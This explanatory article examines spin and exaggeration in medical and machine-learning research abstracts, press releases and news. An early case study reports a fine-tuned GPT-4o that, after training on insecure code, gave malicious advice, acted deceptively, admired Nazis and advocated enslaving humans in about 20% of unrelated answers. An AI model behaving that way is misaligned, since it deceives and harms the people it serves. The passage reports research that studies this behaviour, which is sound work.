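# Spin and exaggeration between research findings, abstracts and press coverage

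## What counts as spin or exaggeration, and how is it measured?

Spin is reporting that makes a result look more favourable or more important than the data show, whether or not anyone intends it. Exaggeration is a claim that is stronger than the one in another document, usually the research paper behind it. Researchers have measured both mainly in medicine, where a finding typically passes from a journal article to a press release (a summary for journalists from a university, journal or funder) and then to the news. The medical studies cover hundreds of papers, releases and stories. For AI alignment, the field concerned with whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, there are only individual cases to examine.

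In one such case, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the paper's publication in *Nature*, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned when the researchers asked it selected questions that had nothing to do with code, whereas the original model's rate was 0%.

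The abstract is more sweeping and, in the passage quoted by Nolan (2025) in the *Fortune* article *Researchers trained AI models to write flawed code*, says that the model "gives malicious advice, and acts deceptively" without giving a rate. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, wrote on X that the model was "anti-human" and admired Nazis, and added that the team could not fully explain the effect. *Fortune*'s headline described the models as "supporting the Nazis and advocating for AI to enslave humans". In the body of the story, Nolan gave the 20% figure and noted that the results came from a research setting, not from ordinary use of AI apps. The press release, issued ten months later, opened with the hedged claim that models trained to behave badly on a narrow task "may generalize" the behaviour. The science news site Scimex carries the same release on its *EXPERT REACTION* page, under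 a title saying that such an AI "will become bad at unrelated tasks too".

Changing "may" to "will" plainly strengthened the claim. The missing 20% is harder to judge because the result depends on what the headline is compared with. It says little that the researchers had not already written in the abstract and Evans's post, so by that comparison *Fortune* did fairly little wrong. A comparison with the two rates shows that the abstract's most quotable sentences had already left out the frequency before any journalist saw them, although Evans did give the 20% figure and Nolan took it from him.

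Alignment researchers usually publish without a journal or a press office. They post a preprint (a paper put online before peer review), often with an announcement on their laboratory's or institute's blog and a thread of linked social media posts summarizing the work. Much of the criticism then appears on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Betley and colleagues did eventually publish in a journal, but the press release came out on 15 January 2026, after Nolan's story of 4 March 2025, so it played no part in the early coverage. Medical researchers who study exaggeration have a peer-reviewed article to compare everything else with, whereas in alignment the nearest equivalent is often a preprint that its authors can still revise.

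### Spin, judged against the results

Most research on spin concerns randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign patients by chance to the experimental treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo. Because of this, a later difference between the groups is evidence about the treatment rather than about who chose to take it. The primary outcome is the measure the researchers name as the trial's main test. By convention, a difference on that measure is statistically nonsignificant when its p-value is 0.05 or more, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur in at least one trial in twenty if the treatment had no effect.

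*Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) looked only at trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome. It defined spin as reporting strategies, "whatever their motive", that highlight a benefit of the treatment despite that nonsignificant result or distract the reader from it. Including only these trials makes spin easier to code, because the coder knows in advance that the main result was nonsignificant and can more easily spot a conclusion that recommends the treatment anyway.

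Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, adapted the classification to trials with any result. Their list of spin includes not mentioning a nonsignificant primary outcome, emphasising a favourable subgroup or secondary outcome, and claiming that two treatments work equally well when the trial merely failed to find a difference. It also includes within-group comparisons, such as reporting that patients on the drug improved during the trial, which can make the drug seem effective even if patients on placebo improved as well. Other items, such as an "inadequate" claim of safety or an "inappropriate" extrapolation, require the coder to judge what counts as inadequate or inappropriate.

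The same team also measured distortion by its effect on readers. Different pairs of assessors read the full article, the press release without the article, or the news story without either. Each pair rated whether patients should get the treatment, on a 1-to-5 scale with "definitely" and "definitely not" at its ends, and the researchers grouped the ratings into beneficial, neutral and not beneficial. If the pair who read the article was neutral and the pair who read the release rated the treatment beneficial, the release counted as an overestimate. This method doesn't require a list of rhetorical tricks, but it uses one pair's reading of the article as the standard for judging the other readings.

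Other teams have defined spin differently. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 reports that measured spin and sorted their definitions into four groups. Twenty reports defined it as reporting practices that distort the interpretation of results, nine as a mismatch between results and interpretation, three as causal language that the study design cannot support, and three as overinterpretation or unwarranted extrapolation. Sources still disagree on whether extrapolation counts as spin. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board* limits "spin" to distortion within the study itself and treats claims about other populations or outcomes as a separate fault. *Spin and Methodological Quality of Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses*, a study of reviews of root-canal treatment, includes extrapolation in three of the 21 items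 on its spin checklist for abstracts.

Nearly all of these definitions concern making results look more favourable. *Press Releases Issued by Supplements Industry Organisations and Non-Industry Organisations* is an exception, because its assessors scored both hype and "denigratory" spin, which unduly plays down a finding that a treatment does harm or does not work. The medical wording also does not fit a result like that of Betley and colleagues well, because exaggerating it makes it more alarming. The phrase "more important than the data show" is the part of the definition that applies to it.

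### Exaggeration, judged against the paper

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases on health research issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They checked whether each release or story went beyond what the paper stated, not whether the data supported the claim. The paper was their baseline document, the text or data against which the coder judges a later claim.

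Sumner and colleagues used the paper as the baseline because they were not experts in every discipline, and experts disagree anyway. Any overstatement in the paper itself therefore goes uncounted. They acknowledged this and argued that their rates were probably too low, since pressure to publish pushes most papers to make the strongest defensible claim or go beyond it. That is an assumption, though a preliminary survey gave it some support, as a surprising number of scientists were willing to call their own press releases exaggerated. The method can also overcount, because when a paper is overcautious, a bolder but justified press release still counts as exaggeration.

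Causal wording was one of three things they coded, and they coded it only for correlational studies, in which researchers observe people without intervening. If wine drinkers have more of some disease, wine may raise the risk, the disease may lead people to drink, or some third factor may lie behind both. The scale has seven levels, from weakest to strongest:

| Level | Example from Sumner and colleagues |
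| --- | --- |
| No statement | (none) |
| Explicit statement of no relation | (none) |
| Correlational | "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" |
| Ambiguous | "drinking wine linked to cancer risk" |
| Conditional causal | "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" |
| Can cause | "drinking wine can increase cancer risk" |
| Unconditionally causal | "drinking wine increases cancer risk" |

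When statements differed in strength, the coders used the strongest. They looked at the title and first two sentences of a press release or news story, because the main claim comes first in news, and at the abstract and discussion of a paper. A caveat (an explicit statement of what the study cannot show) later in a story therefore does not lower the story's level; the coders recorded caveats separately.

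They sorted advice into four levels: none, implicit advice, explicit advice to someone other than the reader (such as doctors), and explicit advice to the reader or the public. For research on animals, cells or simulations, they classed the main statement as explicitly non-human, implicitly human or explicitly human. For example, "a pregnant woman's stress" is explicitly human, but "a pregnant mother's stress" is only implicitly human because the mother could be a rat.

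To see how the coding works, suppose a survey of 3,000 adults finds longer sleep among people who eat walnuts on most days.

| Stage | Wording | Causal level | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results | Walnut eaters slept 20 minutes longer on average | Supports a correlational claim | None |
| Abstract | "Walnut consumption was associated with longer sleep" | Correlational | None |
| Discussion section | "Walnuts can lengthen sleep" | Can cause | None |
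| Press release | "Eating walnuts can lengthen sleep, a study finds" | Can cause | None |
| Thread | "Walnuts linked to longer sleep" | Ambiguous | None |
| News story | "Walnuts make you sleep longer, so eat a handful tonight" | Unconditionally causal | Explicit, to the reader |

Under the rules of Sumner and colleagues, the paper's level is "can cause", because the discussion outranks the abstract. The press release matches that level, the thread is weaker, and only the newspaper exaggerates, once in its causal claim and once in its advice. If the abstract alone is the baseline, the press release already exaggerates by three levels. If the results are the baseline, the scientists made the jump from correlation to cause in their discussion section, and the press office repeated it. The coder's choice of baseline therefore determines whether the newspaper, the press office or the scientists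 are blamed. Yavchitz and colleagues judged spin against the trial's results, but they looked for it only in the conclusions of each article's abstract, so they could not tell whether spin in a press release matched anything in the rest of the paper.

The thread is a borderline case. Its "linked to" is one level above the abstract's "associated with", so it would count as exaggeration, but most readers probably would not notice the difference. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the 2014 study on releases from 2014 and 2015. It also describes an earlier experiment in which readers did not consistently distinguish correlational, ambiguous and conditional wording. When the team behind that experiment reanalysed the 2014 study's data, treating those three levels as one, the rates of exaggeration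 fell but the main pattern held. A change from "associated" to "can" still counts as exaggeration under this revised scale.

The scale captures only part of how the finding about insecure code changed as it was reported. A coder could record that Scimex's "will" is stronger than the release's "may". But causal language is not in itself a fault here, because Betley and colleagues ran an experiment in which they changed the model themselves. The scale also has no level for the omission of "around 20% of the time", so a scheme for alignment claims would have to code that separately.

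### Odds ratios and agreement between coders

Once every text has been coded, researchers can test whether exaggeration in press releases is associated with exaggeration in the news. Sumner and colleagues expressed this association as an odds ratio, the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another. For causal claims, 81% of news stories exaggerated when the press release did, which gives odds of 81 to 19, or about 4.3. When the release did not exaggerate, 18% of stories still did, which gives odds of 18 to 82, or about 0.2. The odds ratio is therefore roughly 20. In terms of probability, news stories were about four and a half times as likely to exaggerate when the release did (81% versus 18%), not 20 times as likely.

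The 95% confidence interval around that odds ratio ran from 7.6 to 51. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. This interval is wide partly because only 34 of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims led to any news.

These figures mean little if two people coding the same press release reach different answers. Raw agreement is a poor check, since coders will sometimes agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

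κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Suppose two coders each mark half of all press releases as spun. They would agree on about half by chance, so if they agree on 78%, kappa is (0.78 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.56.

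Yavchitz and colleagues reported kappas from 0.43 to 0.69 for spin. Sumner and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.88, and agreement on 91% of codes, for the roughly one-quarter of their material that two people coded. The tasks differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but one would expect less agreement on spin. A coder can classify a causal claim by finding the main sentence and matching its verb to a list, whereas coding spin requires knowing what the primary outcome was, noticing what a conclusion leaves out, and deciding whether it overemphasizes the rest. Yavchitz and colleagues called their own coding subjective and had their reviewers settle disagreements by discussion. Chiu and colleagues found that most teams in their review had built their own instrument for assessing spin, and that only 11 had piloted it or tested its reliability.

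Good agreement between coders does not guarantee that they are counting the right thing. In the replication by Bratton and colleagues, two researchers coded every text, but the team still concluded that its measure of exaggerated advice was insecure. Some press officers and journalists had told them that adding advice is sometimes a duty. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the paper offers no advice, a press officer's warning not to eat too much chocolate gets the same code as advice to eat more.

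## How often do medical abstracts claim more than the results show?

Many clinicians read only the abstract of a medical paper, and press releases tend to repeat any spin it contains. The best-known count of spin in abstracts comes from Boutron and colleagues, in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*. Among 616 reports of trials published in December 2006, they found 72 eligible trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome. Two readers then assessed each article using a standard form.

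| Part of the article | Articles with spin (of 72) | Share (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | 13 | 18% (10–29%) |
| Abstract, results | 27 | 38% (26–50%) |
| Abstract, conclusions | 42 | 58% (46–70%) |
| Main text, results | 21 | 29% (19–41%) |
| Main text, discussion | 31 | 43% (31–55%) |
| Main text, conclusions | 36 | 50% (38–62%) |

Spin was more common in conclusions, where authors have more freedom, than in results sections. It was also somewhat more common in the abstract than in the same section of the main text, but with only 72 articles the difference could be due to chance. In 17 abstracts, the conclusions dealt only with how effective the treatment was.

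The 58% figure applies only to null trials. Someone classifying AI alignment papers could identify null results in the same way only if the experimenters had named a main test in advance.

### The main forms, in an invented trial

Suppose researchers randomly assign 60 people with knee arthritis to a new drug and 60 to a standard painkiller to find out whether the new drug works better. The primary outcome is the fall in pain after 12 weeks, measured on a 100-point scale, and doctors consider 5 points the smallest difference that matters to patients. Pain falls by 16 points on the new drug and by 15 on the standard one. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point difference runs from 6 points worse to 8 points better, and the p-value is 0.78.

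The researchers also measure eight secondary outcomes, and one of them, sleep, favours the new drug (p = 0.03). Among the 40 patients under 50, the new drug does better by 13 points (p = 0.04). An honest conclusion might read:

> The new drug did not relieve knee pain significantly better than the standard painkiller (difference 1 point, 95% confidence interval −6 to 8). The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile difference in either direction.

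A spun conclusion from the same data might read:

> The new drug reduced pain by 16 points and was as effective as the standard painkiller. It also improved sleep, and patients under 50 had much better relief. It is a promising option for people with chronic pain.

Yavchitz and colleagues found spin in the abstract conclusions of 28 of 70 trials. The most common form was failing to acknowledge a nonsignificant primary outcome, which means the trial did not show the main effect it was designed to test, such as a new drug working better. This occurred in 14 conclusions. Only about 35 of the 70 trials had a nonsignificant primary outcome, so roughly two in five of those trials' conclusions did not acknowledge it.

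The spun conclusion reports the 16-point fall instead of the null result. Yavchitz and colleagues found this kind of within-group comparison in six abstracts. The 16-point figure is correct, but patients on the old drug improved by 15 points.

Saying "as effective as" treats a nonsignificant difference as proof of equivalence. The confidence interval does not support this, because the new drug could be 6 points worse and a difference of 5 matters to patients. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to set the largest acceptable difference in advance and enrol enough patients for the whole interval to fall within that limit. Yavchitz and colleagues found this error in only five of their 70 abstracts, but several reviews collected by Chiu and colleagues found it was the most common form of spin in null trials. *Spin in dental publications*, a review of studies of spin in dentistry,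 also lists it as the most common form in the conclusions of trial abstracts.

The sentence about sleep and younger patients promotes a secondary outcome and a subgroup. If the two drugs had identical effects and the eight secondary outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The overall difference was 1 point, so if each age group was split evenly between the drugs, the subgroup result implies that the 80 older patients did 5 points worse on the new drug.

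Yavchitz and colleagues found three abstracts that focused on a favourable secondary outcome and four that focused on an inappropriate subgroup. Comparing an abstract with its article can make this kind of selection easier to see. Chiu and colleagues describe a sample of 43 wound-care trials with no clear primary outcome. The main text included at least one nonsignificant outcome in 32 of them, but the abstract included one in only 12.

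"People with chronic pain" extrapolates too far, because the trial enrolled only people with bad knees and followed them for 12 weeks. Six of the 70 abstracts had this type of spin. Spin also occurs in reports of pilot trials, which researchers run to find out whether a full trial is practicable. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* covers 147 such trials in hip and knee replacement. In 120, the authors emphasised the treatment's effectiveness or potential benefits rather than whether a larger trial could work.

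### Why the rates vary so much

The reviews that Chiu and colleagues collected reported rates of spin from 9.7%, in abstracts of lung cancer trials, to 100%, in the main texts of ten trials of implantable defibrillators. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the reviewers counted. The lung cancer team counted abstracts whose conclusions did not match the study's results, while the defibrillator team counted rhetorical practices that included failing to compare risks with benefits, which occurred in all ten trial reports.

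The figures for null trials vary less. Across five measurements, the median share of abstracts with spin was 60.5% (range 40% to 68%). For randomised trials that the reviewers had not selected for a null result, the median was 16.3%, from only two measurements. For observational studies, the median was 30.7%.

A nonsignificant primary outcome was the only factor that several reviews linked to more spin, plausibly because authors whose treatment clearly worked have less to gain from it. But the link is partly built into the method, since one form of spin, failing to acknowledge a null primary outcome, can occur only in trials that had one. *Spin in Randomized Clinical Trials of Top Medical Journals*, by Raygoza-Cortez, Barrera and colleagues, applied an adapted version of Boutron's scheme to 46 trials at low risk of bias. It counted 38 instances of spin in trials with null primary outcomes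 and 11 in the others, and the same caution applies to these figures.

Industry funding made no detectable difference to how often spin occurred. Chiu and colleagues pooled seven reviews covering 1,110 studies and found that industry-funded studies were 1.08 times as likely to have spin as the rest, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.34. The interval rules out a large difference in frequency, but the comparison does not cover how severe the spin was.

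### Causal claims from correlational data

Observational studies may have no failed main test to hide, and their usual fault is describing correlations as causal. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, coded 168 peer-reviewed papers based on correlational data. They estimated that 40% contained a causal claim before any press officer or journalist could have added one.

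They used the more lenient, revised scale, under which "might cause" is acceptable but "can cause" is not. They counted the strongest claim in either the abstract or the discussion, so the rate for abstracts alone may be lower than 40%. Every paper in the sample had also been the subject of a press release from one of 20 UK universities or the medical journal *BMJ*. If press offices prefer papers with bold claims, the rate among all observational papers would also be lower.

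The coders went by wording and study type, not the quality of the evidence. As Bratton and colleagues acknowledge, observational studies can sometimes support a causal conclusion if they are large, other teams have replicated them and the researchers have controlled for other factors. The case that smoking causes lung cancer rests largely on such studies. Some of the 40% may therefore be justified, though probably not most of them.

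### Whether the rates have changed

The closest recent comparison with the 2006 trials is *A cross-sectional study assessing visual abstracts of randomized trials revealed inadequate reporting* (2024). It found at least one type of spin in 55% of the written abstracts for the 101 null trials in its sample, which were published in high-impact journals in six medical fields from 2021 to early 2023. The 58% from 2006 was for conclusions alone, so the rate for whole abstracts was at least that high then. Spin may have become slightly less common since, but with 101 trials the sampling error is about ten percentage points either way.

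Studies of single fields give similar figures. Prescrire's *Beware of "spin" in clinical trials* cites a study that found spin in 56% of the abstracts of 116 null trials in psychiatry and psychology journals from 2012 to 2017. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) reports spin in 35 of 66 abstracts (53%) from allergy and immunology journals.

Other counts are much lower. Muller, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Do infographics ‘spin’ the findings of health and medical research?*, found spin in 26% of 119 abstracts of null trials, published from 2018 to 2020 in journals in the top fifth of their fields. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* put the rate at 33% in that field's five highest-impact journals in 2019 and 2020. Most of the gap between 26% and 55% probably comes from how strictly the coders judged, and perhaps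 from which journals they included. The 2024 study and Muller's both sampled trials with a visual summary in well-ranked journals, and spin is unlikely to have halved by 2020 and then doubled again by 2023.

Very high recent figures need the same care. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* counts failure to mention adverse events as spin, and 90% of its 160 abstracts did not mention any. The coders also found overenthusiastic interpretations of nonsignificant primary outcomes in 77%, so missing adverse events do not account for all of the spin.

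Few studies apply one method across many years. *The reporting quality and spin of randomized controlled trials of endometriosis pain* reports that spin grew more intense from 2010 to 2023 but declined in journals with an impact factor above 3. It included only 21 null trials from those 14 years, too few to establish either trend.

In *Analysis of 567,758 randomized controlled trials published over 30 years reveals trends*, Otte, Vinkers and colleagues (2022) searched by computer for phrases that describe a result as almost significant, which allowed a far larger sample. About 9% of trials contained such a phrase, and the overall share stayed stable. "A positive trend" became more common and "failed to reach statistical significance" less common, which hints at more favorable wording. But these phrases are a poor proxy for spin, since an author who writes "failed to reach statistical significance"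 is openly reporting that the result was not significant.

*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) suggests that computers cannot yet replace the coders in these studies. The paper automates one step, checking whether the outcome that trial authors report matches the one they had named as primary. Three small language models voting together were right 90% of the time, but always answering "no match" would have been right 79% of the time. Those models are much less capable than current ones, so the result is weak evidence of what a stronger system could do.

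### Spin or reasonable interpretation

Some of what coders count as spin is defensible. A p-value of 0.06 provides almost as much evidence as one of 0.04. Authors who know of four earlier trials that favoured a drug can reasonably stay hopeful after a small fifth trial with an unclear result. Secondary outcomes can also matter. If the new drug in the invented trial caused fewer stomach ulcers than the standard painkiller, many doctors would prefer it even though it relieved pain no better.

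Authors can also err in the opposite direction. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) found that poor interpretation was common in the abstract conclusions of null trials. Their definition of poor interpretation included putting too much weight on nonsignificance. An author who concluded that the new knee drug is no better than the old one would be ignoring a confidence interval that extends to 8 points better. A coder looking for spin would not record that mistake, because it does not make the treatment look better.

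The objection is strongest against the items that depend most on judgement, such as optimistic language. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer, and optimistic language in 20 of those. Typical examples were calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging" or mentioning a "trend toward improvement". Such phrases do little to mislead a careful reader if the confidence interval is given alongside them.

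Leaving out the primary outcome or recommending a treatment that failed its main test is much harder to defend. There is occasionally evidence of intent. Chiu and colleagues quote an internal drug company email whose writer asked how to make a comparison "sound better than it looks on the graphs".

Boutron and colleagues' severity scale helps to separate serious cases of spin from arguable ones. It rates spin as "high" for features such as expressing no uncertainty, not acknowledging the null result or recommending the treatment for clinical use. Across the reviews that used the scale, Chiu and colleagues found high spin in the conclusions of 141 of 474 abstracts of null trials, or about 30%.

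## Do machine-learning papers overstate their own results?

Many machine-learning papers probably claim more than their results support, but nobody has produced a figure comparable to the 58% for null trials in medicine. Most of the recent evidence comes from large conferences such as ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, which publish much of the field's peer-reviewed work. The researchers who gather it often use language models instead of human coders.

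Machine-learning researchers rarely name a primary outcome in advance, so someone rating their papers for spin cannot start from a null result the way Boutron and colleagues did. Researchers usually compare their method with others on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with a score), and can decide after seeing the results which datasets and comparisons to put in the abstract. Sumner and colleagues' scale of causal language doesn't help much either, because machine-learning researchers mostly run experiments, which can support causal claims.

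Machine-learning papers more often overstate benchmark performance (this method is the best), generality (what held for two models holds for AI in general) or their understanding of mechanism (this is how the model works inside). NeurIPS asks authors to confirm that the claims in the abstract and introduction match the results. But the form, which *Affective AI Safety* (2026) reproduces, warns that a "No" answer "will not be perceived well by the reviewers", so authors have little reason to give one.

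### Claims to be the state of the art

*Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) reports that between 20% and 41% of paper abstracts at each of six large AI conferences in 2025 used "state-of-the-art" or a variant. This counts uses of the phrase, so it would include an abstract reporting that state-of-the-art models fail at some task.

The usual evidence for such a claim is the best average score across a benchmark's datasets. Oh argues that readers take it to mean more than that, and tests three things they may assume:

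- **Size:** the lead is not negligible. Oh takes the difference between two models on each dataset and divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences (Cohen's d). A value of 0.2 or less fails.
- **Consistency:** the leader wins on most datasets. Winning on 60% or fewer fails.
- **Stability:** the ranking does not depend on a few datasets. If removing 20% of them or fewer reverses it, the leader fails.

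Suppose a new method and an old one have these accuracies, in per cent, on an invented benchmark with five datasets:

| Dataset | New method | Old method | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 79 | 80 | −1 |
| B | 84 | 86 | −2 |
| C | 90 | 91 | −1 |
| D | 69 | 70 | −1 |
| E | 78 | 63 | +15 |
| Mean | 80 | 78 | +2 |

The new method has the higher mean but does worse on four of the five datasets, so it fails the consistency test. It also fails the stability test, because without dataset E the old method leads by 81.75 to 80.5. It narrowly passes the size test, with a Cohen's d of 0.27 (the mean difference of 2 divided by the differences' standard deviation of about 7.3). "Highest average accuracy on this benchmark" would be an accurate description, but "outperforms the state of the art" would lead many readers to expect better results on their own data, even though the new method did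 slightly worse on most of the datasets tested.

Oh applied the tests to ten public leaderboards for language, vision, speech, video, tabular data and forecasting, comparing every pair among the top 20 models (14 for forecasting). The leader failed at least one test in about 52% of all 1,702 pairs, ranging from 39% on a benchmark of knowledge in 57 subjects to 75% on a forecasting benchmark. Cases like the invented one are fairly common. The model with the better mean failed to win on more than half of the datasets in 12% to 45% of pairs, depending on the leaderboard.

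Oh compared leaderboard entries and did not check whether anyone had called the leading model state of the art, so the 52% does not measure how often papers overstate their results. A model can also fail the consistency test because the benchmark mixes very different skills, and its average is then not very informative. But failures are more common among top-ranked models, where state-of-the-art claims are most likely. On the 57-subject test, the failure rate was 53% among the top ten models and 20% among the top 60.

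Oh also overstates one result. The main text reports a failure rate above 50% on all ten leaderboards, even at the most lenient threshold, but the rate is below 50% on four of them at the standard thresholds.

### Claims about AI in general and about mechanism

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined papers that test language models in applied fields such as medicine and law. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than about the models tested (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). Their hypothetical example is a study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and concludes that language models "fail at clinical diagnosis". Such a claim is too general, but it makes AI look worse. Gringras and Salahshoor did not check whether the general claims were true of newer models, so some may be true.

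Claims about mechanism are common in interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 such papers with what the papers' methods could establish. One common method is the probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's internal activity. If a probe works, that activity contains information about the concept, but the model may not use it. Writing that the model "encodes" the concept can suggest that the model uses it.

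The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding under human oversight and rated 53.5% of the claims as stronger than the method supports. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space probably doesn't explain the overstatement.

The result depends heavily on how one interprets ordinary words. The coding rules class "encodes" as the strongest kind of claim, but the same paper's checklist for authors classes it as a claim of mere association. The coders also put "may encode" at the same level as "encodes", whereas Bratton and colleagues accepted "might cause" in medical papers. Joshi and colleagues themselves warn against citing the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy.

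### Scoring claims against the paper's own evidence

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to score overstatement of any kind. They collected 659 papers from ICLR and 213 from NeurIPS, along with their public peer reviews. Eight openly available language models voted on which sentences in each abstract and introduction stated the paper's own contribution, which yielded 10,641 claims. The models then searched the body of each paper for text, tables and figures supporting each claim.

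Each model scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), once with only the evidence from the paper and once more with each peer review added. The team averaged these scores for the claims set aside for testing. The reviews are worth including because a reviewer may notice a missing experiment that a language model would overlook.

The reviews changed the scores little. They raised the average by 0.028, and scores with and without them had a correlation of 0.79. Reviews tended to raise low scores and lower high ones, which James and colleagues interpret as better calibration. It could also be regression to the mean, since extreme scores on a first attempt are usually less extreme on the second.

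To show what the scores mean, the team took a claim from one member's earlier paper and rewrote it at different strengths. The paper was about how embeddings, the numbers a language model uses to represent text, move during training. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper had experiments but no proof. A version beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1.

James and colleagues then trained a smaller model to predict the scores. Its predictions were off by 0.153 on average. Training raised its concordance correlation, their main measure of accuracy, from 0.323 to 0.578. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and falls when a model ranks claims wrongly or consistently scores them too high or too low.

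But the smaller model had to predict the average scores from the eight language models. The 0.578 therefore measures how well it imitated them, and is little evidence of whether they were right. In a small check against people, two evaluators with PhD-level expertise rated 30 claims. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.62 between their ratings and the automatic ones.

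RIGOURATE is better evidence that overstatement can be scored automatically than of how common it is. It reports no overall rate to compare with the medical ones, and its sample would not give a reliable one because the team kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score.

### Separating style from content

A bold abstract may simply describe a strong result. To account for this, *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) compared each paper's abstract with others written from the same results. The study used a language model to extract the methods and results from 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. A language model then used this material to write 30 new abstracts per paper, each in a different persona, such as an overly cautious statistician or the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. GPT-4o compared the original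 abstract with each new one and chose which of the two made stronger claims.

Qiu and colleagues turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. It gives each abstract a strength π, and the probability that abstract A beats abstract B is:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The style score is the logarithm of π, so an abstract that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons between them. The original abstracts scored from −4.7 to 4.5.

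The average score fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023. Qiu and colleagues attribute the rise largely to authors writing with language models. They estimate that, in the 2024 and 2025 submissions, language models wrote 9% of the text in the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts and 21% in the highest-scoring tenth.

Their tables allow a rough check. The average rose by about 0.4 points between the submissions of 2017–2023 and those of 2024–2025, and the personas' abstracts averaged about one point above the earlier originals. If authors' use of language models has the same effect as the average persona, they would have had to use models to write about 40% of the text to explain the whole rise. The estimated share across all abstracts is about 15%. This may be too low, because the same method identified only 57% of the text in the personas' abstracts as written by a language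 model, when all of it was. Correcting for this gives about 27%. On these assumptions, language models explain between a third and two-thirds of the rise.

Bolder abstracts also received more attention. After controlling for reviewers' ratings, year and subfield, a one-point higher style score was associated with about 25 more citations, three more mentions in news outlets and blogs, and two or three more tweets. By comparison, a one-point higher average reviewer rating was associated with about 89 more citations. Style scores had no detectable relationship with reviewers' ratings.

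Qiu and colleagues conclude that how authors present research "can strongly shape" how others receive it. On Sumner and colleagues' scale, that is a "can cause" claim, but the data are correlational. Authors at famous laboratories may write more boldly and also get more citations for reasons unrelated to their wording.

### How far to trust an automatic judge

Both scoring systems have some support from human readers, but the checks are limited. Qiu and colleagues recruited 42 people with computer science degrees, and their majority vote matched GPT-4o's choice in 88.4% of 69 comparisons. Only 24 of those comparisons involved a real abstract; the rest were between two personas. The participants and GPT-4o saw only the two abstracts, not the results, so they could judge which abstract made stronger claims but not whether the results supported them.

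Qiu and colleagues also gave a language model the abstract, methods and results and asked it to rate overclaiming directly, from 1 to 10. Most ratings were 2 or 3. A higher rating went with about 26 fewer citations, though this was barely significant, while a higher style score went with more citations, so the two measures probably capture different things. The scores in RIGOURATE are closer to the direct ratings, so it is risky to combine the two papers into a single account of hype.

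The measured rate of overstatement also depends on who judges the claims. Joshi and colleagues had seven language models recode all 186 interpretability claims with identical instructions. The share of claims judged stronger than the method supports ranged from 34% with DeepSeek V3 to 66% with Mistral Large. It was 42% with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 53.5% in the main coding, where the same model had more tools and human oversight. All seven models agreed on whether a claim was too strong for only 48% of the claims.

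People do not agree much better on this sort of question. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) had two people code the abstracts of 30 interpretability papers. Kappa was 0.56 for the type of causal claim and 0.26 for whether the authors disclosed their assumptions. The first figure is within the range that Yavchitz and colleagues reported for spin in medicine.

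Language models can agree closely when the question has a definite answer. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three models checked whether a review had caught errors from a known list, and their verdicts correlated at 0.90 or higher. Stronger models than the ones in these studies would probably read papers more accurately, but there is no such list for overstatement, so someone would still have to decide whether "encodes" is an overstatement.

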